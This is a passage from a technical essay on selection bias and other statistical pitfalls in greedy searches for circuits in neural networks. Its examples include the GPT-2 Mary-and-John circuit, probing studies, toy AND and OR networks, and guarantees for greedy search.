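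The bias is worst when the true effects are equal. If two heads account for most of a behaviour, as in the path-patching study of GPT-2 small, the search will find them on almost any sample and barely overstate their effects. The calculation is more relevant to the eighth or tenth pick, which is chosen from many heads with similar small effects.

When the heads' true effects differ, noise can also make the search pick an inferior head. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, gives three definitions of the "winner's curse", two of which are useful here. One compares the winner's estimate with the winner's own true mean, which corresponds to selection bias. The other compares the estimate with the true mean of the best available option, and gives a smaller number because the winner may not be the best. Both the exaggerated score and the wrong choice matter to a researcher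 who wants to find the right heads.

### Stopping too early

Many searches stop as soon as the score reaches a threshold, so the chosen set is too small and its score is too high.

Suppose the threshold is 0.85, and the sets the search builds have true scores of 0.80 with nine heads, 0.82 with ten, 0.84 with eleven and 0.86 with twelve. With accurate measurements, the search would stop at twelve heads. If selection adds 0.06 to the measured scores, nine heads appear to score 0.86, so the search stops there and the researcher reports that nine heads are enough.

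The error in the size is roughly the error in the score divided by the amount that each further head adds to the score. It can be large because score curves tend to flatten out. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) defines a circuit's size as the smallest number of connections, on a fixed grid, that reaches 85% of the full network's score. In one of its curves for the Mary-and-John task, the score jumped from 0.73 to 0.87, then rose slowly to 0.89, 0.90 and 0.91. If those scores were 0.03 too high, the circuit at 0.87 would be at 0.84 and would fail the threshold. Sizes on the grid roughly double at each step, so even a one-step error is large. The study also reports the area under the curve, which is a sensible addition because it doesn't depend on where the curve crosses a threshold.

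A search can also stop too early when the heads are added in a fixed order. Suppose the threshold is 0.84 and the true scores for seven, eight, nine and ten heads are 0.79, 0.81, 0.83 and 0.85. If each measured score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the search will stop before the tenth head 36% of the time and after it 20% of the time. Stopping early is more likely because each size is another chance to cross the threshold by luck, and the search ends at the first crossing.

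In practice this effect is probably weaker. The errors at nine and ten heads will be similar, because the prompts are the same and the two sets of heads are nearly the same. If the errors were identical at every size, stopping too early and stopping too late would be equally likely, whereas the inflation from choosing among heads always makes stopping too early more likely.

### LAWFUL: a greedy search over 18 components

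*LAWFUL* (Chen, Parker and Arora, 2026) describes a greedy forward search small enough to follow in detail. The network takes motion-capture recordings of a person wearing 53 markers and predicts the signal a radar would receive. Under the Doppler law, the signal's frequency shifts in proportion to the person's speed towards or away from the radar. The researchers rescaled this speed in the recordings and checked whether the predicted frequency shift changed by the same factor. Their score is one minus the ratio of the network's squared errors to the variation the law predicts. It has the same form as R², so the analogy with regression is almost literal here. The intact network scored 0.988.

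The network's 18 components are its attention heads and two blocks of neurons. To test a set of components, the researchers ran the network on the original recording and replaced only that set's activations with those from the rescaled recording. A good set would produce the full network's response to the new speed.

They set targets from 30% to 90% of the intact score, in steps of ten points. For each target, the search started from the previous set and kept adding the component that most reduced the gap to the intact score. Once it reached the target, it tried to remove the components it had just added, in eight random orders, and kept the smallest set that resulted. (The 30% and 40% targets gave the same three components as the 50% target.)

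| Target | Components chosen | Largest gap allowed | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 0.494 | 0.49 |
| 60% | 4 | 0.395 | 0.35 |
| 70% | 5 | 0.296 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 6 | 0.198 | 0.18 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.099 | 0.09 |

The nine components recover 91% of the intact score. Choosing nine of the 18 one at a time takes at least 18 + 17 + … + 10 = 126 comparisons, not counting removals.

The components were chosen and scored using the same recordings of a person walking in random directions. These recordings are a fair test of whether the network follows the Doppler law in new situations, because Chen and colleagues held them out of training, but they are not a fresh sample for testing the circuit.

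As a control, the researchers patched the same nine components but took the activations from a randomly chosen stretch of the recordings instead of the matching one. The gap rose from 0.09 to 3.05, with a standard error of 0.05. This shows that the matching activations matter, but it doesn't compare the nine components with any other nine. The standard error comes from repeating the random draw with ten seeds, so it reflects how the control's result varies with the stretches drawn. It doesn't cover the choice of recordings, and the 0.09 has no standard error.

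Sampling error may also be larger than the number of data points suggests. Each data point is a window of 256 frames that starts 32 frames after the previous one, so neighbouring windows share seven-eighths of their frames. The researchers accounted for this elsewhere in the paper, when they tested how well simple regressions could predict the person's speed from the activations. They trained and tested on separate stretches of time with a gap of eight windows between them, just enough to avoid overlap. A similar split would have given them a fresh sample for the circuit.

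Even so, the bias probably did not change which components were picked first. In the half of the network that handles time, the block of neurons left a gap of 1.30 on its own, while the best single head left 3.00. (Gaps can exceed 0.988 because this kind of R² can be negative.) Only an enormous sampling error would reverse that order. The size of the circuit is more doubtful. Adding three components to the first six only reduced the gap from 0.18 to 0.09, and the final set of nine met the 90% target by 0.007. If the nine scored 0.01 lower on new recordings and the intact network scored the same, they would miss the target and the search would need a larger set.

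The check of necessity uses the same recordings, but selection biases it less because the researchers did not choose the nine components to improve its result. When they patched everything except those components, the gap was 3.50, so the rest of the network hardly responded to the change in speed.

### Adding heads to the off-by-one circuit

The single round of search in *Function Induction and Task Generalization* involved many more candidates and raised a circuit's score from 78.4% to 89%. The task was to continue a list of sums in which every answer is one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3. The original circuit had 18 of the 672 heads in Google's Gemma-2 9B, so the researchers tried the other 654 and added the six that helped most.

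The paper used 100 prompts by default and reports no separate sample for scoring the enlarged circuit, so the 89% is best read as a score on the sample used to choose the components.

Measured one at a time, the six heads added 3.13, 2.33, 2.29, 1.96, 1.86 and 1.67 percentage points, or 13.2 in total. Together they added only 10.6. If the prompts were the same both times, this shortfall means that the heads partly duplicate each other's work, and selection bias can't explain it.

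The gains have no standard errors, but the noise can be roughly estimated from how few heads passed the researchers' cutoff. Only seven of the 654 changed the score by more than 1.5 points in either direction. Suppose every head had an average effect of zero, and the errors were normal with the same standard error. That standard error would have to be about 0.6 points for only 1% of the heads to pass the cutoff, and the best of the 654 would then appear to add about 1.8 points. The three largest gains are clearly above that, while the three smallest are about what luck would produce. This estimate is only a rough guide because heads surely differ in how much their effects vary.

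Other evidence supports two of the heads with those three smallest gains. The researchers had already picked out both, plus one more, because the answers shifted when they added the heads' outputs to simple prompts that contained no sums. When they ablated the three heads they had picked out along with six from the original circuit, accuracy on a letter-shifting cipher fell to 0%, compared with 36% when they ablated only the six. The head that added 1.96 points has no such support, and its attention pattern didn't fit any role in the proposed circuit.

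The same study contains a small example of how researchers currently deal with noise. In Llama 2, an older model from Meta, one head had an effect of 2.12%, just above the 2% cutoff for inclusion. The researchers dismissed it as noise because it didn't behave like any of the expected types of head. They may well be right, but they would have kept a head that passed just as narrowly and looked plausible.

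### The statisticians' request

Maleki and colleagues call for methods of multiple hypothesis testing to validate circuits when researchers screen thousands of neurons. They point out that many findings in mechanistic interpretability rest on small sets of examples or on qualitative judgement, and they worry about cherry-picking and about interpretations that overfit specific inputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study of a dead salmon that made the case for correcting for multiple comparisons in neuroscience.

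The review is good evidence that statisticians recognise the problem, but it doesn't measure the size of the bias. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) is one early attempt at the kind of method the review calls for. It selects 129 features with a procedure designed to keep the expected share of false discoveries to 10%.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, treat the scores of connections as noisy estimates and use bootstrapping to find the connections whose scores stay consistent. Their circuits were more faithful than those of earlier methods on several tasks, as one would expect if noise had distorted the earlier searches. But they also made two other changes, including replacing the usual greedy construction with an exact optimisation, so the improvement can't be attributed to bootstrapping alone.

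### Has anyone measured the drop?

The direct test would be to run a greedy search on one sample of prompts, score the chosen set on that sample and on a fresh one, and repeat this with many independent pairs of samples. The average drop in score would be the selection bias. No published study appears to have done this for a greedy component search, although several have come close.

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) has nearly the right design. It runs a forward greedy search for up to 12 heads, stops at the first set that passes two thresholds, and uses separate batches of prompts for selection and evaluation. It also records the set at every size, which would let a researcher separate the effect of the inflated score from that of early stopping. In some conditions, however, inputs repeat across batches, so the evaluation batch is not really new data.

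*Represented Is Not Computed* reports its circuits' accuracy on fresh data but not on the data used to select them. Its greedy search kept the attention routes whose removal lowered a small arithmetic network's accuracy on a validation split. On the test split, the resulting circuits averaged 93.4% accuracy and the full networks 99.8%. Part of that difference may be due to selection bias, and part to leaving out most of the routes. Without the circuits' accuracy on the validation split, readers can't tell how much each contributes.

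Some other studies repeat the search without measuring the drop. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, rediscovers each circuit on three resamples of the data and reports how much the circuits overlap. *Induction Meets Biology* repeats the whole process on five new subsets to check that its comparisons between tasks are consistent.

A single pair of samples isn't enough to test for selection bias. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) used one set of prompt pairs to rank heads in a model that handles images and text, and another to choose how many heads to keep. The best size was 64 heads, which changed the model's choice of the next panel in 44% of cases. On a third set, the same heads changed it in 61.9% of cases. Selection can't have caused this 18-point rise on fresh data, so the third set was probably just easier to influence. A difference this large between samples would hide a selection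 bias of a few points, so the test needs many repetitions.

The closest thing to a measured drop comes from a search of another kind. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, collected 100 pairs of equally large circuits for which the faithfulness score preferred the circuit that reproduced the network's answers less well. They suspected that ablating everything outside the circuits had distorted the comparison. To test this, they restored the normal activations on some of the connections outside the circuits and checked whether the score now preferred the better circuit. For each pair they tried ten random selections of connections at each of five sizes, using 100 prompts. They then tested the first success at each size on 100 fresh prompts:

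| Share of connection groups restored | Pairs corrected on the search prompts | Still corrected on fresh prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 92 | 92 |
| 40% | 88 | 87 |
| 20% | 84 | 82 |
| 10% | 76 | 66 |
| 5% | 72 | 60 |

Almost all of the large restorations held on fresh prompts, but one in six of the smallest ones, which typically involved a single group of connections, failed. If smaller restorations have weaker effects, the regression formula predicts this pattern, because a search exaggerates weak effects much more than strong ones. But Geng and colleagues picked the first of ten random tries that worked, whereas a greedy search picks the best candidate at every step. They also recorded only whether each correction held, so the table can't be used to estimate how many points a greedily chosen circuit's score would fall.

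## The view that fresh prompts remove the bias

On this view, selection bias is a real mistake but easy to fix. After a search, a researcher can freeze the chosen set, write new prompts and score the set on those. If this avoids the bias, it matters less that nobody has measured the drop in score. The view also holds that regression is a misleading comparison, because regression data are usually scarce, whereas new prompts are easy to write.

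### Scoring a frozen set

Let A be the selection sample, B a fresh sample and C the set that the search chose using A. Write f(C) for the expected score of C on prompts of this kind, and f̂ for a score measured on a sample. If the prompts in B are independent of those in A, then

$$E\left[\hat f_B(C)\mid A\right]=f(C)$$

B didn't influence the choice, so the errors on B average out to zero. (The faithfulness score is a ratio of averages, which adds a slight bias, but the search doesn't cause it and it shrinks quickly as prompts are added.) The result holds for any search, including one guided by hunches, and the researcher doesn't need to know how many candidates were rejected. Leeb and Pötscher's impossibility theorem is not an obstacle, because the researcher doesn't have to work out how the search distorted the first score.

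Rescoring also takes little compute. A greedy search for ten of GPT-2 small's 144 heads computes 1,395 scores. With 100 prompts per score, that makes 139,500 runs of the ablated network. The same number of runs could score the final set on 139,500 fresh prompts. If the score varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the average would be about 0.001. Far fewer prompts would still give a useful estimate, although estimating the score to within a percentage point with 95% confidence would take nearly 10,000.

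Economists can't produce more recessions to study. If they set aside half of their data for an estimate free of selection bias, the standard errors grow by about 40%, and the search also gets worse because it uses only half the data. Medical researchers can recruit more patients, but slowly and at great expense, and each patient in an ordinary trial gets either the drug or the placebo. By contrast, a researcher studying a neural network can run the same prompt through the intact network, then with ten heads ablated, then with any other ten ablated. Since the network is deterministic, the difference between two runs is exactly the effect of the intervention on that prompt. If the replacement activations come from randomly drawn prompts, the researcher can average over several draws, as Geng and colleagues did with three per prompt.

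*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by a researcher who studies artificial networks, lists the advantages of this work over brain research. The first is that researchers can record every neuron's response to as many stimuli as they like.

### Three splits for 36 languages

Researchers were separating selection from scoring before most of the work on circuits. One example is *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, the 2020 study that greedily chose neurons for a probe. The researchers measured how many neurons are needed to read a grammatical property of a word, such as its tense or gender, in 36 languages. They compared BERT, an early Google transformer that represents each word in a sentence with 768 numbers, with fastText, an older system that gives a word the same numbers in every sentence.

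The study used one part of the data to fit the probe, a second to choose 50 neurons and a third to score them. About 35 of BERT's 768 neurons were enough to recover a reasonable amount of the information, compared with about 10 for fastText. These numbers are rough readings of where the curves flatten, so a difference as small as that between 35 and 30 means little. But the study measured the large gap between BERT and fastText on words it had not used to choose the neurons.

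The data came from sentences that linguists had annotated by hand, so the researchers couldn't simply generate more. Splitting the data into three parts excluded some rare forms, such as the Spanish future tense, because the researchers dropped any grammatical value with fewer than 100 distinct words in any part.

### A probe that needs fitting only once

To avoid training a new probe for every candidate set, the researchers assumed that a word's activations follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution, with a separate mean and covariance for each grammatical value. For tense, they fitted one distribution to the past-tense words and another to the present-tense words.

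For a chosen set of neurons C, let h_C be a word's activations on those neurons. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the word has value v:

$$p(v\mid h_C)=\frac{p(v)\,\mathcal N(h_C;\,\mu_{v,C},\Sigma_{v,C})}{\sum_{v'}p(v')\,\mathcal N(h_C;\,\mu_{v',C},\Sigma_{v',C})}$$

Here p(v) is how common the value is, 𝒩 is the height of the normal distribution, μ is the mean of the chosen neurons for words with that value, and Σ contains their variances and covariances. Any subset of jointly normal variables is also jointly normal, so to test a different set of neurons, the researchers only had to pick out the matching entries of μ and the matching rows and columns of Σ. They fitted the distributions once and could then score tens of thousands of sets.

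Real activations often don't follow a normal distribution. When that distribution fits badly, adding a neuron can make the probe's predictions worse, even though the extra neuron can't reduce the information available. The researchers therefore reported "lower-bound" metrics, which give each set of neurons the best score that any of its subsets achieved. If 40 neurons score worse than the first 35, the 40 get the score of the 35.

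Taking the highest estimate is a further selection, made on the data that were supposed to be fresh. Each estimate is a fair estimate of a lower bound on the information, but the highest of several is too high on average and can exceed the true bound by luck. The effect is probably small here. Suppose the highest estimate comes from 50 equally good nested sets whose errors have a correlation of 0.95 because the words and most of the neurons are the same. The formula for the best of many candidates then gives an overstatement of about half a standard error. The researchers could have avoided this by choosing the best subset on the second part of the data.

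The Gaussian probe's poor fit was a much bigger problem. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* tested the probe on random sets of BERT neurons, using a scale on which 1 means the probe removes all uncertainty about the property. The average score was −0.15 with 10 neurons, −1.20 with 50 and −1,067 with all 768. A negative score means the probe did worse than a guess based only on how common each value of the property is. Taking the best subset makes the curve look flat where it would otherwise fall.

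### Fresh sentences, familiar words

Splitting the data by sentence leaves many of the same words in every part, so a probe can do well on the third part by remembering that a particular word is feminine. In *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, a follow-up study of 43 languages, Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022) prevented this by splitting the data by dictionary form, so that all the forms of a word ended up in the same part.

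They then ran the greedy selection on the test part, which would have biased any score they reported for the chosen neurons on that data. But their main result was the share of top 50 neurons that two languages have in common, which averaged about 20%, compared with about 6.5% for two random sets of 50 from 768. Selecting on the test data probably did not inflate the overlap. Each language has its own test words, so noise in the selection would tend to pick different neurons for different languages and lower the overlap.

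### Encoded but not used

Testing on fresh data doesn't change what a score measures. A probe's score measures whether a property can be read from the chosen neurons, but the network may not read it from them itself. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) tested this on multilingual BERT by comparing three rankings of its neurons: the greedy ranking from the Gaussian probe, a ranking by linear probe weights, and a simple ranking by how much a neuron's average activation differs between, for example, masculine and feminine words.

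The greedy ranking was the most informative for a probe when the sets of neurons were small. Antverg and Belinkov then changed the top-ranked neurons and looked at which word the network predicted. In most cases they could set 200 to 400 of the 768 neurons to zero before the error rate changed, and the choice of ranking made little difference. This suggests that the few dozen neurons a probe needs are far from necessary for the network's output.

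A subtler intervention worked better. They shifted the chosen neurons towards their average for the other grammatical value, then counted how often the network produced the right word in the wrong form, such as "slept" for "sleeps". These are the results for one layer in each of three tests, at the point where changing more neurons stopped helping:

| Test | Greedy Gaussian ranking | Linear ranking | Difference in averages |
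|---|---|---|---|
| English tense, layer 2 | 26% (150 neurons) | 39% (60) | 38% (30) |
| Spanish number, layer 12 | 16% (140) | 23% (150) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender, layer 7 | 31% (50) | 29% (50) | 33% (30) |

Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the simple ranking tends to find neurons that the network uses. But the comparison favours that ranking, because the intervention moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between its averages, and the simple ranking picks the neurons with the largest difference. Neither of the two probe-based rankings has this advantage over the other, and the linear one did better in eight of the nine cases in their main table. So the neurons that looked best on fresh data in the first test were mostly the worst in the second. More fresh words would not have revealed this, because the probe would still have measured the same thing.

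### An 18-neuron circuit for agreement

Researchers can avoid that problem by choosing components for their effect on the network's output. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, did this for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. They used pairs of prompts such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors", which call for "is" and "are". They searched for components on 400 training pairs and scored the result on 192 others.

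Earlier tests had suggested that a single attention head was the main carrier of the subject's number. To find the neurons that work with it, Yao and colleagues ranked candidates with a gradient-based method and added a few by hand, for a total of 21. They then greedily pruned three using the training pairs, each time testing the removal of every remaining neuron and dropping the one that mattered least. The final circuit had 18 neurons and the head.

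Yao and colleagues tested sufficiency by patching rather than by ablating everything else. They ran the network on one sentence of a pair, copied in the circuit's activations from the other, and measured the change in the network's preference between the verbs, expressed as a difference in log probability. On the 192 evaluation pairs, the preference for the correct verb was 3.48 before the swap and −2.29 after it. Changing the subject itself would have taken it to −3.48, so the circuit produced (3.48 + 2.29)/(3.48 + 3.48), or 83%, of the full change. Replacing the circuit's activations with averages removed 78% of the preference.

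The ranking covered more than 100,000 neurons, so some could easily have ranked highly by luck. Scoring the selected neurons on separate pairs removes this bias without any correction for the number of candidates. The 83% should be about right for this sentence type.

### One template is one observation

All those prompts follow one pattern: "The", a subject, a preposition, "the" and another noun. The training and evaluation pairs use the same 16 subjects and six prepositions, so only the combinations are new. With 16 possible second nouns, singular or plural, the template has at most 16 × 32 × 6 = 3,072 pairs. A researcher could run them all and have no sampling error, but would still know only how the circuit performs on this template.

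Yao and colleagues checked this by changing the prompts:

| Change to the prompts | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|
| None | 83% |
| 13 new subjects | 82% |
| 36 new pairs of verb forms | 85% |
| Real sentences from Wikipedia | 82% |
| No second noun ("The guard") | 78% |
| An adverb before the verb ("The guard near the doctors often") | 42% |

The circuit passed most of these tests, some of them demanding. But when one extra word was added to the prompt, swapping the circuit's activations no longer reversed the network's preference. Yao and colleagues suggest that the neurons near the output may work only directly after a noun. Testing more fresh pairs from the original template could not have exposed this weakness.

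The failure is not selection bias as defined here, since that compares scores on prompts of the same kind. It matters because researchers usually want to explain a behaviour, such as agreement, and a template is only one of the forms that the behaviour takes. Say that a circuit's true score varies between templates with standard deviation τ and between prompts within a template with standard deviation σ. If a researcher draws T templates at random and n prompts from each, the standard error of the average score is

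$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{T}+\frac{\sigma^2}{Tn}}$$

With τ = 0.15 and σ = 0.5, 10,000 prompts from one template give a standard error of 0.15, nearly all of it from the choice of template. The usual formula, which treats the prompts as independent draws from the behaviour, would give 0.005. Ten prompts from each of 20 templates, 200 in total, give a standard error of 0.05.

In practice, researchers choose a template because it is convenient or because the network does well on it, which is worse than choosing one at random. Scores can vary a lot between templates. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports one test in which a GPT-2 circuit found on sentences about two people scored an already poor 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences about three people.

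### Held-out prompts that join the search

A sample of prompts is no longer fresh once someone acts on the result. If a researcher scores a circuit on held-out prompts, finds the score disappointing, changes the ablation method and tries again, the held-out prompts have started to influence the choice.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that held-out data can greatly overstate accuracy when they are also used to choose variables. In an experiment modelled on Freedman's, the data were 10,000 variables of pure noise and a random yes-or-no label, with 10,000 observations for training and another 10,000 held out. A simulated analyst kept the variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both samples and was at least one standard error from zero in each. This looks like good practice because every variable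 has to replicate. The analyst then used up to 500 of these variables to predict the label by vote. The measured accuracy was over 63% on both the training and the held-out data, although the true accuracy was 50%.

The 63% follows from the truncated-normal formula. A noise variable's correlation is at least one standard error from zero in the training data 31.7% of the time, and at least one standard error from zero in the same direction in the held-out data 15.9% of the time. Multiplying these shows that 5.0% of the variables, or about 500 of the 10,000, meet both conditions. Their correlations in the held-out data average φ(1)/(1 − Φ(1)) = 1.53 standard errors. A standard error is 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so each variable's correlation with the right answer averages only about 0.015. Across 500 variables these correlations total 7.6, while the sum of the variables has a standard deviation of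 √500 = 22.4. The vote is therefore right with probability Φ(7.6/22.4), or about 63%.

Someone could easily do the same with attention heads by testing each head on held-out prompts, keeping those whose effects replicate, and reporting the set's score on the same prompts. Comparing a few finished circuits introduces much less bias. Choosing the best of ten equally good circuits overstates its score by at most about 1.5 standard errors if their errors are independent, and by less if the circuits overlap. If scores vary across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5, the overstatement is at most about 0.06 with 192 held-out prompts and 0.008 with 10,000.

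Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to reuse held-out data safely, in which the analyst has access to the data only through an algorithm. The algorithm compares the training and held-out results. If they roughly agree, it returns the training result, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the held-out data. If they disagree, it returns the held-out result with random noise added, and it allows only a limited number of disagreements. In the noise experiment, this prevented the overfitting. They write that the only safe approach known before this was to collect a new held-out sample after every decision based on the old one. That is impractical for most scientists, but someone with a prompt template can do it in seconds if the template has enough combinations. It is still impractical when people have to write or annotate the prompts.

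### A fair score for a poor set

Rescoring a set on fresh prompts changes the researcher's estimate of how well it performs, but not which components it contains. In the earlier example of a search that stopped at nine heads when it needed twelve, fresh prompts would show that the nine fall short of the threshold, but not how many heads are missing or which ones to add. If the researcher resumes the search until the score on the fresh prompts reaches the threshold, those prompts become part of the selection sample, and the final set has to be scored on another fresh sample.

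Testing on fresh prompts can give an accurate score to a poor set of components, as results from Geng and colleagues show. They ran four search methods on 100 prompts at a time, then used separate prompts to measure how often each resulting circuit gave the same answer as the intact network. One task was to complete three-letter acronyms, for which earlier researchers had published a circuit of eight attention heads. The published circuit agreed with the network 88% of the time. Thirty circuits of the same size, found by a method that learns which connections to keep, averaged 33% agreement. Testing on separate prompts correctly showed that these circuits were bad, but a researcher with only those thirty would still have had no good one.

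To get a better set, the researcher has to use more prompts in the search itself. Suppose two heads would raise the score by 0.03 and 0.02, and the difference between their effects has a standard deviation of 0.3 across prompts. With 100 prompts, the search will rank the worse head higher 37% of the time. With 10,000, it will almost never do so. Being able to generate prompts at will helps here too, but the researcher has to run them for every candidate in every round, which takes more compute than rescoring only one set.

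## The view that more data would not settle the matter

On this view, a greedy search could return the wrong components even if a researcher ran it on every possible prompt. The scores would then be exact, so no head would be chosen by luck and selection bias would be zero. But the search would still evaluate components one at a time, although they interact, and the score might not measure what the researcher wants to know.

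### Two toy networks with exact scores

In a toy OR network, either of two heads, A or B, is enough to produce a behaviour. Any set of components that contains at least one of them scores 1, and every other set scores 0.

In the first round of a greedy search, heads A and B each raise the score from 0 to 1. Suppose the search breaks the tie by taking A, perhaps because A comes first in the list. The score has reached 1, so the search stops, and the researcher reports that A carries out the behaviour. A is sufficient, but if the researcher ablates it from the intact network, B takes over and the score stays at 1. Fresh prompts can't reveal that the search left out B, because A alone scores 1 on those too.

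Exact ties are rare in real networks. If A's true score is 0.95 and B's is 0.94, noise will often determine which one the search chooses in a small sample. With a large enough sample, the search will choose A every time. The choice is then stable and the score accurate, but the researcher still doesn't learn about B.

In an AND network, heads A and B add to the score only when both are included. Suppose the pair contributes 0.8, four minor heads contribute 0.05 each, and the other 138 heads of a network the size of GPT-2 small contribute nothing. The best two heads are A and B, but a greedy search for two heads will miss both. Neither adds anything on its own, so the search picks a minor head in the first round and another in the second, for a final score of 0.1.

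A larger budget helps little. Once the search has all four minor heads, the score is 0.2 and no single head improves it, so many searches would stop. If this one has to continue, A and B are tied with 138 useless heads. With random tie-breaking, it will add 47 more heads on average to get A or B, and only then will adding the other improve the score. The researcher ends up with about 52 heads, although A, B and one minor head would have scored 0.85.

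Testing every pair of heads in the first round would find A and B, but it would take 10,296 scores instead of 144. Testing every group of three would take 487,344.

Backward elimination works well on the AND network, because ablating either A or B from the intact network lowers performance by 0.8. On the OR network, it does no better than forward selection. It removes whichever of the two heads it tests first, because removing one changes nothing, and must then keep the other. Ranking heads by their individual ablation effects is even worse on this network, because ablating A or B alone has no effect.

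### AND and OR in GPT-2

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for AND and OR connections in GPT-2 small using two tests. First, they put a corrupted activation into a normal run, which detects AND connections because breaking either one breaks the pair. They also put a normal activation into a corrupted run, which detects OR connections because restoring either one is enough. They labelled a connection AND if only the first test found it and OR if only the second did. If both tests found it, they treated it as making a separate contribution.

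The labels were checked by removing one or two connections into the same component. Removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two, while removing one OR connection did little. The OR result partly follows from the labels, since an OR connection is by definition one that the first test missed. The Mary-and-John circuit gives more convincing evidence. Its OR connections into a component came almost entirely from heads with the same role, as one would expect of backups, while its AND connections usually came from heads with different roles.

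Chen and colleagues built circuits using both tests. Ablating these circuits did more damage than ablating circuits of the same size built with the first test alone, but the faithfulness scores hardly differed. A researcher who judges circuits only by faithfulness would therefore have no reason to look for the missing backups.

Wang and colleagues allowed for backups when they checked whether each head belonged in their circuit. A head passes if ablating it makes a large difference when at least one set of the circuit's other heads is off. In the OR network, A passes when B is off, and B passes when A is off. For most heads, they switched off the other heads with the same role. This works if the circuit already includes the backups and the researcher knows what they do, but a search that stopped at A would not have included B.

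### When greedy search is provably near-optimal

Greedy search comes with a guarantee if components have diminishing returns, meaning that a component never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it. Mathematicians call such a score *submodular*. *Less is More* (2025), a paper on finding the parts of an input that drive a network's output, gives the standard definition. For any sets S and T with S contained in T, and any component c outside T,

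$$f(S\cup\{c\})-f(S)\;\ge\;f(T\cup\{c\})-f(T)$$

The guarantee also requires the score to be monotone, which means that adding a component never lowers it. Let O be the best possible set of k components and Sᵢ the greedy set after i picks, and let the empty set score 0. Adding all of O to Sᵢ would bring the score to at least f(O). With diminishing returns, the separate gains of O's components must total at least as much as their joint gain, so at least one of them closes 1/k of the remaining gap. The greedy pick does at least as well:

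$$f(O)-f(S_{i+1})\;\le\;\left(1-\frac1k\right)\bigl(f(O)-f(S_i)\bigr)$$

After k picks, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of f(O), which is less than 1/e, or about 37%, so greedy search achieves at least 63% of the best possible score. If the best ten heads score 0.90, the ten that greedy search picks score at least 0.59.

The OR network satisfies the condition, because adding B raises the score by 1 when the set is empty and by nothing once A is included. Greedy search reaches the maximum score here, but the guarantee covers only the score, not whether the search finds both heads. The AND network breaks the condition, because adding B raises the score by nothing when the set is empty and by 0.8 once A is included. With a budget of two, greedy search got an eighth of the best score, and weaker minor heads would have made that fraction arbitrarily small.

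Whether adding components brings diminishing returns depends on the score as well as the network. Suppose the researcher instead scores a set by how much of the behaviour disappears when it is ablated from the intact network. In the OR network, ablating A or B alone does nothing and ablating both destroys the behaviour, so greedy search selects neither. In the AND network, ablating A alone does as much damage as ablating the pair, so adding B does not raise the score.

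Real networks don't satisfy the condition exactly. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) describes an early greedy search over attention heads in GPT-2. The researchers gave the model sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", replaced some heads' attention patterns with those from the version ending in "he", and measured how the model's preference between a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation changed. Ten heads matched the effect of all 144. The researchers noted that their score was neither submodular nor monotone, so the 63% guarantee did not apply. Many heads reduced the effect, so ten heads that increase it can match the total without doing everything the 144 do.

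The same study has some evidence that interactions were weak. When the researchers added up the heads' separate effects, the sum differed from the joint effect by only 0.7 to 11.3%, depending on the model and dataset. If effects simply add up, greedy search finds the best set of every size. Similarly, Chen, Klusowski and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding Randomization in Greedy Model Search* that forward selection in regression picks the best subset when the predictors are uncorrelated. However, a small difference between the totals is weak evidence of additivity, because OR pairs and AND pairs shift the sum in opposite directions and could cancel.

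*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* uses a version of the guarantee that allows some interaction between components. This version depends on γ, roughly the lowest ratio of components' separate gains to their joint gain. Greedy search achieves at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best score, which is 63% for γ = 1 and 39% for γ = 0.5. In the AND network, A and B gain nothing separately and 0.8 jointly, so γ is 0 and the guaranteed share of the best score is also 0.

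The researchers tested the condition on Pythia-410M, a language model with 384 heads, using prompts with different numbers of two symbols in four arrangements. Their score combined ablation and patching, with 1 as a perfect result. Between 17 and 31% of the additions they tested lowered the score, and the lowest ratios ranged from −5.8 to −2.6, so their greedy search had no guarantee. They then compared greedy search with the best sets in pools of eight heads, small enough that they could try every combination. The largest gap between the greedy and best scores was 0.021 to 0.043, depending on the arrangement.

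So greedy search can do well even where it has no theoretical guarantee. But with only eight heads to choose from, the search has few ways to fail. In the AND network with all 144 heads, it failed because minor heads looked better than A and B. A small pool might contain no such minor heads, or only one of A and B.

### Greedy search against an exact integer program

For larger problems, researchers can sometimes find the exact optimum with an integer program, which finds the best combination of yes-or-no decisions under given constraints. In 2025, Nikankin and colleagues used one to choose connections for circuits. Each connection already had a fixed importance score from EAP-IG, the gradient method. The program chose the set of connections with the highest total score, subject to a size limit and the requirement that every part of the circuit be connected.

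The usual greedy method, which builds the circuit backwards from the output, can miss an important connection that lies behind a weak one. The integer program did much better on total score in early experiments, but this hardly carried over to faithfulness. The table gives each method's average distance from perfect faithfulness across circuit sizes, with no other changes to the method:

| Task and model | Greedy | Integer program |
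|---|---|---|
| Mary-and-John, GPT-2 small | 0.041 | 0.037 |
| Mary-and-John, Qwen-2.5 | 0.025 | 0.024 |
| Mary-and-John, Gemma-2 | 0.056 | 0.065 |
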